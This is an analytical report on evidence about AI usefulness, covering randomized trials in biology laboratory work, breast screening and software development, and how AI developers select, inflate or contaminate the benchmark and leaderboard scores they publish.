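In both of these settings, people could do the work without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that most participants could not complete. The criterion was whether a beginner could carry out laboratory procedures that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Leading models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, and governments wanted to know whether those scores meant that the models could help amateurs misuse biology.

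Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and a randomly selected group could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the differences on individual tasks were statistically significant. The largest difference on a single task was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded.

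With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for an 18.8% success rate without AI, but at the rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also reached more intermediate steps. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but not against a modest one, and even a modest increase in the number of people who can make a dangerous virus might matter.

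The participants' experience helps explain why models with strong benchmark scores did not have a larger effect. Experts write benchmark questions in technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

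### A narrow system in breast screening

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested a system with a much narrower task. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (2026) that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. In interim results, using AI had also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

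The trial counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between one screening and the next, an outcome that neither the software nor the radiologists could influence by how they labelled a scan. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial's 106,000 women may have been too few to detect a difference in an outcome this rare. If 2 women in every 1,000 developed such a cancer, a trial would need about 500,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12% drop.

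The higher detection rate needs some care as well. It comes from

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + cancers found between screenings)

For every 100 cancers found between screenings in the control group, the percentages imply that about 282 were found at screening. The equivalent numbers for the AI group are 88 between screenings and 363 at screening. AI-supported screening therefore found about 81 more cancers, but only 12 fewer appeared before the next appointment. Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would have been found later or would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second leads to needless treatment, and only longer follow-up can distinguish them.

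This is still much stronger evidence of usefulness than there is for any of the language models in the other trials. The software received the same kind of image every time, so no patient had to decide which symptoms to mention, and trained specialists used its output within an established routine. However, use by specialists does not guarantee success. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI help did not make radiologists any better at reading chest X-rays, even though the AI alone outperformed them.

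### Why scores and outcomes diverge

A benchmark usually stops at the model's answer, but in most workplaces someone then has to check it. Suppose refund staff check every draft and start again whenever it is wrong. Then

time per request = checking time + share of wrong drafts × deciding time

If staff take six minutes to decide a request and four to check a model's draft, and must redo the 20% of drafts that are wrong, the average is 5.2 minutes per request, a saving of 13%. If checking takes five minutes, the average rises to 6.2 minutes, and the model slows staff down. The model saves time only if its accuracy is higher than the checking time divided by the deciding time. This may partly explain why the experienced developers METR studied in early 2025 saved no time, since people who already work fast have less time to save.

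Test items also tend to include all the information the model needs, which may not be true in use. The shop's staff may know that a courier lost a van full of parcels last week, while the model has only a suspicious number of reports of missing deliveries. Developers in METR's study had the same difficulty, because the AI lacked knowledge about their projects that nobody had written down.

Rare errors can outweigh a good average. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 to write a program for the same statistical task 20 times. The task, from a 2016 competition, was to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 partly simulated datasets. Three programs failed to run. Eight were about as accurate as middling human entries, but two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations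 would be considered large.

The average error of the 17 working programs was about 19 billion standard deviations, which describes none of them. The share of programs that ran, 85%, is just as uninformative. An analyst would immediately notice an error of 100 billion standard deviations, so the program whose typical error was about three might do more harm in practice. These results come from one model on one task, so they give little idea of how common such errors are.

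Trials can miss rare errors too. If the model makes a disastrous mistake once in every 1,000 refunds, a trial with 1,860 requests in the model's group has a 16% chance of containing no such mistake. The retailer therefore has to keep checking real cases after a successful trial.

Results can also change as people get used to a system. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so unfamiliarity is a less likely cause of the slowdown. They could not observe what happens when people reorganise their work over months. In the laboratory trial, people with AI models found them less helpful by week eight than in week two, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped. Mondal and Bhardwaj warn that immediate gains can hide a later loss of skill, which a short trial will not detect.

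### What survives a change of model

One objection to trials is that developers replace models faster than researchers can publish. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published their paper in February 2026. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had to add GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 while their experiment was still running. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to harm.

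A trial's length depends mainly on how often the outcome occurs and how soon it appears. Breast cancers take years to show up, whereas the retailer could compare a model with its staff in about a month. Much of the delay in the published trials came after data collection had ended.

The size of an effect is the finding least likely to hold for newer models. By early 2026, METR already believed that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, so the 19% slowdown is now a historical result. Likewise, the laboratory trial is not evidence that the models of late 2026 would give beginners little help, and the paper on the trial warns against treating its result as a worst-case estimate.

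Findings about people's judgement should last longer. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the slowdown. That conclusion rests mainly on 16 developers, so it needs replicating, but a better model would not obviously make its users better at estimating how long a task would have taken without it.

Bean and colleagues' results also refute the general assumption that a model with a high exam score will help the people who use it, by providing a clear counterexample. They don't establish whether a particular new model has the same weakness. A model that asked about missing symptoms and gave one firm recommendation could close much of the gap. In Hong's test of November 2026, high general scores still did not guarantee useful work, although the test did not measure how well people worked with the models.

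Researchers can also design trials that are easier to repeat. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. But the design measures only the improvement from one model to the next, and a single programming task is weak evidence about other work.

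The retailer could keep its own evidence current by always sending a small random share of requests to staff who work without the model, and comparing each new version's results with theirs. This will become more expensive over time, because the retailer has to keep enough staff in practice at deciding refunds unaided.

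## Which evaluation results AI companies publish

The retailer can try only a few models on live requests. When a new model comes out, hardly anyone has results from real work, so buyers turn to the developer's launch announcement, which compares the model's scores with those of its predecessor and some rivals. The developer chooses which evaluations to include and which settings to run them under.

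### What companies highlighted in 2025

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogued 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases in 2025. Of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. A few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, the programming test LiveCodeBench and the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. A buyer comparing two companies' models would often have found few tests in common.

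Some of this variety is harmless. An image generator and a coding model need different tests, and a benchmark that came out in November had little time to appear in a second release. Few developers will be interested in a test of one job, so some of the 146 may be the application-specific evaluations that buyers need.

General tests were still prominent. Baack and colleagues classified benchmarks by what their makers claim to measure, and the second most popular category was the vaguely defined "general knowledge application". Many makers of benchmarks in this category claim to measure knowledge or reasoning broadly, but their benchmarks mostly test science, engineering and especially mathematics. These makers often say little about construct validity and present results as progress towards artificial general intelligence.

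Different developers also presented the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on how they portrayed their models. This can be valid because programming problems, for example, can test reasoning as well as coding, but claiming that a benchmark tests a broader ability such as reasoning requires more evidence.

Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work more as flexible marketing material than as standard measurements. The inconsistent labels support the point about measurement, but counts of benchmarks cannot establish a marketing motive. The study covers announcements but not model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany many releases, so a result missing from an announcement may still be public.

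*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more favourable view of developers' choices. It collects benchmarks from the headline tables of five companies' release reports and keeps those that at least two of them cite, assuming that independent choices identify important evidence of capability. However, the choices may not be independent, since once one company publishes a score, its rivals may publish theirs because a missing score would look bad.

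### Release pages in late 2026

Some newer announcements give more room to computer use and professional work than to exam questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* lists 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026, and at least eight of them reported scores on the exam-question benchmark MMLU or a version of it. OpenAI's September 2026 release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no MMLU score. Its tables start with computer use and professional work, and include health, cybersecurity and database migration.

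The page still lists GPQA Diamond, but the six models in that row score between 92.6% and 96.0%. On a 198-question test, that range is about seven questions, too few to rank the models reliably.

The newer results are closer to what a buyer wants to know, but companies often publish little evidence that they are valid. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 50.0% on "Internal Design Tasks", compared with 35.8% for Claude Fable 5, and 40.9% on "Internal Data Science Tasks", compared with 34.7%. The page does not describe the tasks or explain how OpenAI marked them, so outsiders cannot judge from these scores whether the tasks represent a designer's work or whether a good designer would agree with the marks.

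OpenAI gives more detail about its results on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers. It ran the Claude models itself, adjusted all scores for answer length, and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% and the best Claude model scored 60.9%. Because the judge was an OpenAI model, the 2.5-point lead could partly reflect a preference for the style of OpenAI models.

Companies also publish praise from customers. The GPT-6 Astra page quotes the trading firm Jane Street and the software company Cognition, which both mention good results on internal tests without giving a score. Anthropic published early customers' accounts of how they had tested Claude Fable 5. These customers may have excellent application-specific evaluations, since they know their own work and depend on the results. But the developer chooses whom to quote, and readers don't know how many other customers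 tried the model or what they found.

Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), opens with finished projects, including three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. A computer-checked proof shows that a model can do such work, but not how often similar attempts fail, which a buyer would need to know before relying on the model.

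Eight days later, OpenAI published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* under the heading "A new standard for professional work". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. When Hong tested the same two models on Epoch AI's own work that month, Fable 5.2 led by 17 points. Both results can be accurate because the tasks differed, but a buyer who read only the announcement would have seen only OpenAI's result.

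OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's leaderboard results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Such notes matter because excluding tasks can change a score, for example by raising it if the tasks were hard.

The tests that companies emphasise can change within a year. According to DevContentOps' *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.2* (2025), OpenAI featured GDPval prominently when it launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the model won or tied against human experts on about 70.9% of tasks. Fortune (2025) also highlighted the model's performance on a benchmark of professional tasks. The GPT-6 Astra page has no GDPval score. OpenAI may have dropped the test because leading models were nearing the maximum score, but readers can no longer follow the company's progress on it across announcements.

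System cards, also called model cards, contain more detail but serve a different purpose. The capability sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) cover biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A company uses such results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they are of limited use to a retailer that wants to know how well a model handles refunds. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers varied considerably in how they reported tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

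Some companies publicly correct their system cards. Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added a list of changes to the model's *System Card* (2026). One change corrected a result on Vending-Bench, which tests how well a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The card originally stated that the model did best at maximum effort, but it had done best at high effort. The effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on a task, so a buyer who relied on the original card might have paid more for worse results.

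### How settings affect a published score

The notes at the end of a release page can matter as much as the tables. OpenAI states that the scores on its GPT-6 Astra page "are the maximum at any effort", meaning the highest score across the model's effort settings. A buyer who can choose the best setting for a task may well get the same performance. But if several settings work equally well, the highest score is partly luck, and a customer who picks that setting can't count on getting it again.

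The harness can matter much more. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar environments, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, contrasts this with a score of 63% from the benchmark's own evaluators. OpenAI says it used its own harness, with two settings changed to match real-world performance better, and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. If the harness accounts for the gap, both scores are correct but describe different systems, and a buyer needs to know which system resembles the product on sale.

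The page also includes results on which OpenAI's model loses. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many subjects, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%. GPT-6 Astra also trails Fable 5.1 by 4.5 points on a general index from Artificial Analysis. These results are evidence that OpenAI doesn't hide every loss, but they appear in tables at the end of a page that opens by calling the model "the world's most intelligent", so someone who reads only the first few paragraphs will miss them.

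### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In principle, a public leaderboard takes the choice of results away from developers. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

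A 100-point lead means users should prefer the leading model about 64% of the time, while a 17-point lead means about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about two million of these contests and found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately, then publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 variants on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

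To test how much a company could gain by withdrawing its lower scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap was not unusual, but a company allowed to withdraw the lower score would have gained four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

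Private testing also gives developers more data. When the researchers entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but there was little benefit on other tasks. A developer with more Arena data could therefore raise its model's leaderboard ranking without making the model much better at anything else.

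Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The Arena's organisers disputed their conclusions, replying that a developer who chooses to submit more models for testing is not treating others unfairly, and that publishing scores for unreleased models makes no sense because nobody can use them. The second point is a reasonable objection to listing every prototype beside finished products, but the organisers could still state how many variants a company had tried before its score was published.

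The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on the public Arena leaderboard was tuned for conversation and was not the version people could download. Meta had labelled the entry experimental and said the company tries many custom variants. The Arena's organisers said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. A Meta executive separately denied claims that the company had trained its models on test sets.

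Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Every score in a table made this way can be accurate even though no single model achieved them all. For example, if one version scores 85% on conversation and 70% on coding, and another scores 75% and 80%, the table could list 85% and 80% in the same column, although neither version achieves both.

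### The best of ten equal variants

Picking the best of several variants tends to find a better model, but it also favours the luckiest score, as it would when the retailer chose among 20 versions of its instructions. If all the variants are equally good, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, then

expected best score = true score + c × standard error

where c depends only on the number of variants.

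| Variants tested | c | Inflation if the standard error is 2 points | Inflation if it is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 22 |

With ten equally good variants and a standard error of 2 points, the best score will on average be about 3 points too high. The last column uses roughly the standard error from Singh and colleagues' test of identical copies, so it gives a rough estimate of how much luck alone could add to a score on the Arena, although a model with more votes would have a smaller standard error.

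Reporting only the best score from several model variants can reverse a ranking. Suppose one company has ten variants, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and its rival has a single model with a true accuracy of 82%. The first company's top score will average about 83%, three points above the variants' true accuracy, and will beat the better model's score about two thirds of the time.

Singh and colleagues simulated the same strategy, but their estimates of its benefit are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The gain also depends on how much the variants differ, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what Meta or Google gained.

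The inflation is smaller when all the variants answer the same benchmark questions. If the variants share three quarters of the error variance, the remaining error is half as large as the total error, and ten variants add about 1.5 points instead of 3.

### The funding of FrontierMath

A developer can also influence a benchmark by paying for it. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it highlighted the model's score on FrontierMath. According to Branford and Kraft, OpenAI had funded the benchmark, OpenAI and Epoch AI had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the o3 announcement, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

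Epoch AI replied in January 2025 that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and accepted that it should have negotiated harder for permission to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It said OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but not to a held-out set. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3.

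Branford and Kraft argue that such a deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. Their argument is fair as a criticism of the secrecy, because readers of the o3 announcement could not take the connection into account, but it is not evidence that the score was wrong. A company with access to the problems could benefit without training on them, for instance by choosing the version of its model that solved them best. Comparing scores on the problems OpenAI had seen with scores on equally difficult held-out ones would test whether access had helped, without relying on the company's promise.

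### Whether the published numbers are accurate

To check whether developers' published scores are reliable, Epoch AI ran one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond and compared its results with the published ones.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
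| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, which was between 2 and 3.2 points. None of the differences was statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed.

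This is good evidence against gross exaggeration on a test that almost everyone cites. Even Llama 4 Maverick, whose Arena entry caused trouble, had a published score within three points of the independent one. But the check cannot rule out small inflation, because a difference would have to be roughly four to six points to be significant. A company could gain three points by picking the best of ten equal variants, and that gain would go unnoticed.

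The standard error is also probably too large for this purpose. Most of it comes from the small number of questions. For DeepSeek R1, for example, √(0.717 × 0.283 / 198) is 3.2 points, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Because the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, that part of the error should largely cancel out. Six of the seven scores that companies published were higher than Epoch AI's, and across all seven the companies' scores averaged 1.1 points higher. Differences in prompts or settings could easily explain a gap that small.

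*GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than developers reported. Developers' scores can also be difficult to check. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards switched some requests to a different model. On ProgramBench, one of the affected tests, this fallback rate was 100%.

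Ho and colleagues tested for selective reporting by estimating models' capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published results and once from ten on which they had not. If companies were tuning their models to the benchmarks they publish, or publishing only their best scores, models should look more capable on the first group. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence of this. However, the comparison used few benchmarks, and it is less able to detect gaming by the whole industry than by a single company. If every developer tuned its models equally well to a benchmark, the method would tend to treat the benchmark as easier.

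Neither check covers the choice of which results to publish, which can mislead readers even when every number is correct. Suppose two models are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, and the difference between their scores on each benchmark follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each model will lead on about ten. If the first company publishes only the ten on which its model leads, readers will see an average lead of about 2.4 points. Anyone who reruns those ten tests will confirm that lead, but the second company could publish an equally accurate table of the other ten, showing its own model ahead.

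Readers can detect this kind of selection only if they know which tests the company ran. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* recommends that developers state publicly, before testing, what evidence would indicate that a model had become substantially more dangerous. If a company similarly listed its tests of professional work before it had the scores, readers could see which results were missing.

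## Why competition underfunds validity work and what could change that

Any company could list its tests before running them, but a company that did this alone would have to publish its bad results while its rivals hid theirs. Checking whether a score supports the claims based on it has a similar drawback, because the company pays for the work and much of the benefit goes to others.

### What a company gains from each kind of result

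Suppose a developer can spend its evaluation budget on a general capability benchmark or on a test of refund decisions. Every customer and investor can understand a claim to have the most capable model, but a refund score interests only shops and the firms that sell them software. Companies have reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to top tests such as ARC-AGI (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking is Broken*), which suggests that high general scores are worth a lot to them.

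Publishing the refund test could also do harm. Its cases would contain customers' details, and the ones that fooled the model would be useful to fraudsters. Even the existence of the test might reveal which product the developer plans to launch next. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye defines information as proprietary if revealing it lowers a firm's future cash flows, and uses this definition to explain why managers disclose selectively.

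Validation work also helps rivals. If a developer pays experts to correct errors in a public benchmark, its competitors can use the corrected version for free, and one of them may outscore the developer on it.

Finally, a developer with a high score has little to gain from testing whether the score is valid. A study that would settle the question might have an 80% chance of supporting the score. If buyers already put the chance at 80%, the study will raise their confidence to 100% four times in five and otherwise lower it to zero. Their confidence will still average 80%, so the developer gains nothing on average from paying for the study. If buyers take the score at face value, the study can only lower their confidence. The developer benefits on average only when buyers are more sceptical than they should be.

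All four incentives are inferences from what companies stand to gain, because companies rarely explain why they did not run a study. The clearest statement of a motive comes from an academic team at the research institute Inria in Paris. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes the French-English language models the team built. The team considered removing benchmark items from its training data but decided against it, because it expected to be compared with models whose developers had not removed such items thoroughly and was not sure that removing them was in its interest.

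### Why silence should count against a company

Economic theory gives some reason to expect companies to be more open. The "unraveling" argument holds that sellers who cannot lie will end up revealing everything. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) traces the argument to papers by Grossman, Hart and Milgrom from 1980 and 1981, and *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains it step by step, starting with the firm that has the best news.

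Suppose four developers have scored 90, 70, 50 and 30 on the same refund test. If none publishes, buyers will assume that each scored the average, 60. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing. Buyers then assume that the two silent developers average 40, so the one with 50 publishes too. Only the developer with 30 is left, and buyers can infer its score from its silence.

This works only if buyers know that every developer has a score. A developer that never ran the test has nothing to publish, so if some have not run it, silence is no longer proof of a bad result. Economists have studied this problem since Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not affect their firms' earnings. In a simple version, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a share p of developers has run the test. A developer that has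 a score will publish it only if it is above

cutoff = 100 × √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The cutoff is the score buyers expect a silent developer to have. If three quarters of developers have run the test, those scoring below 33 stay silent. The cutoff rises to 41 if only half have run it.

Voluntary disclosure should therefore work better for well-known general benchmarks than for application-specific evaluations. People outside the company know that a large developer can run GPQA Diamond, so a missing score looks suspicious, but few of them know whether it has tested refund decisions.

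Buyers also need to know how many tests a company ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who can run extra experiments and choose which outcomes to reveal to a receiver, who can't see how many were run or what the hidden ones found. Knowing the number of tests can reverse a buyer's conclusion. Suppose a good model passes each of a company's tests 80% of the time and a mediocre one passes 50%. If the company ran five tests and its model passed them all, the result is about ten times as likely from a good model as from a mediocre one. If the company ran ten tests, and its model failed five, it could publish the same five passes, but the full record would be about nine times as likely from a mediocre model as from a good one.

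The burden of disclosure can also keep companies quiet, for instance when they must remove customers' details before publishing a score. If every developer has a score but publishing it is as burdensome as losing ten points of reputation, developers scoring below 20 will stay silent.

Even when buyers have reason to be suspicious, they may not be suspicious enough. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024), some people who received selected evidence partly overlooked that someone had selected it. Food labels are a practical example. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) reports that makers of healthier products tend to disclose nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often don't, and that mandatory labels change what people buy.

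### A model of underinvestment

A company that published everything might still spend too little on finding out what its scores mean. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model this with a score made up of three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise / B

Quality is what the public wants to know, bias is systematic error, and B is what Esposito and Zhang call the benchmark's validity. Halving B doubles the noise and quadruples its variance. B depends on how well the items separate the leading models. An item adds most to B when its difficulty is close to those models' ability, and adds less if it has leaked into training data.

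The benchmark's producer pays the full cost of raising B but captures only a share α of the value, where α is less than 1. The rest goes to buyers, regulators and rivals who use the benchmark without paying. The best investment for society and the best one for the producer therefore satisfy different conditions:

society: marginal value = marginal cost

producer: α × marginal value = marginal cost

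To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a producer with α = 0.2 is deciding how many rounds of expert checking to buy for a benchmark.

| Round | Value to everyone | Value to the producer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £500,000 | £100,000 | £50,000 |
| Second | £200,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 |
| Third | £80,000 | £16,000 | £70,000 |
| Fourth | £30,000 | £6,000 | £80,000 |

The first three rounds are worth more to society than they cost, but the producer will pay for only one.

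The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that α is below 1, and Esposito and Zhang list the size of α as an open question. It probably varies widely. A retailer that tests models on its own cases captures most of the benefit, so it has good reason to pay for the tests. The shortage should be worst for work that many buyers would share, such as a study of whether leaderboard scores predict refund accuracy. Each buyer instead builds a private test, and Esposito and Zhang point out that these efforts duplicate one another without adding to shared evidence.

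B is also narrower than validity in the usual sense. Esposito and Zhang treat failure to measure the right construct as part of the bias term, and raising B does not reduce that term. A representative refund test on which every leading model scores 98% would have a low B but would be good evidence that they can all do the job. The argument about underinvestment still holds, because studies of bias also cost money for those who run them and benefit everyone else.

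Esposito and Zhang also argue that validity becomes more expensive as AI models improve, because harder items require scarcer experts. Their evidence is pay data from micro1 on more than 1,000 professionals. micro1 recruits and supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that expert judgement is scarce and undervalued. On average, the professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. The data are reasonable evidence that difficult tasks cost more, but not that costs rise ever faster as AI models improve, as Esposito and Zhang assume in their model.

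### Influence over what a benchmark contains

The same paper explains how competition can distort a benchmark as well as leave it short of money. A company can spend effort on changing how much each item counts:

new weight = original weight + λ × effort × advantage

Advantage indicates whether the item favours the company, and λ is how easily the benchmark's design can be influenced. The company has more incentive to interfere when λ is higher or when a high score brings a larger reward, so the incentive grows when regulators or large buyers start to rely on the benchmark.

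Esposito and Zhang think companies are more likely to influence which items are chosen than their numerical weights. The mix of cases can decide which model wins the refund test, so the developer of a model that is good at routine requests could gain by sponsoring a benchmark full of such requests, even if every item and every mark were correct.

The way organisers choose questions can also favour some models by accident. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five particular models had failed. This put those five at a disadvantage against any new model, even one of equal ability that happened to fail different questions.

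Esposito and Zhang do not measure how often companies influence benchmarks in this way. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is documented, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI steered the choice of problems.

### Whether a shared leaderboard makes models alike

If everyone competes on the same leaderboard, developers might all build the same kind of model. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, find that this need not happen. In their model, each developer divides its investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding to maximise

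payoff = average weighted chance of beating a rival − cost of investment

Developers can end up with the same mix of strengths if they are equally good at turning investment into each capability, but they can stay different if they have different advantages. In one example with two developers and two skills, each developer gets four times as much from investing in its stronger skill as in the other, and invests only in the stronger one.

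Raman and colleagues then examined ratings of 422 models on LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, from March 2024 to September 2026. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they found that in 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer was either relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for example, consistently did better in creative writing than expected from its overall strength.

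Developers also caught up where they were behind. Each additional ten points behind the leader was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%.

The study is good evidence that models can converge in overall rating without becoming interchangeable. Raman and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that leaderboards caused either pattern, or that different strengths on the Arena lead to different results for users. All the ratings come from votes on the same site, so a lasting advantage in "coding" could partly be an advantage in pleasing the people who vote there.

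For a retailer, the convergence makes general scores less useful and its own refund test more valuable. But in the model, developers have little reason to supply such a test. A capability with no weight on the leaderboard adds nothing to a developer's payoff, so refund decisions would improve only as a by-product of investment in something else. Raman and colleagues note that evaluators could redirect investment by changing the weights. This gives the people who run leaderboards considerable influence and makes it more important that the weights reflect work users need done.

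### The incentive to contaminate

Godey and colleagues' decision not to remove benchmark items led them to model contamination as a game. Each developer chooses a level of contamination from 0, for none, to 1, for training on nothing but benchmark data. Its payoff is

m × (own level − rivals' average) − a × own level − b × chance of detection − fixed cost

Here m is the value of the score advantage, a is the damage to the model's other abilities, and b is the penalty for getting caught. The fixed cost applies to any developer that contaminates at all.

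Suppose m is 5, a is 1, b is 5, the fixed cost is 0.3, and the chance of detection is the square of the contamination level. Whatever its rivals do, a developer does best at a level of 0.4, which leaves it 0.5 better off than abstaining. Every developer therefore chooses 0.4, and none gains an advantage over the others. Each ends up with a payoff of −1.5, compared with zero if none had contaminated. If the penalty b is raised to 20, the best positive level falls to 0.1, where the gain no longer covers the fixed cost, so every developer abstains.

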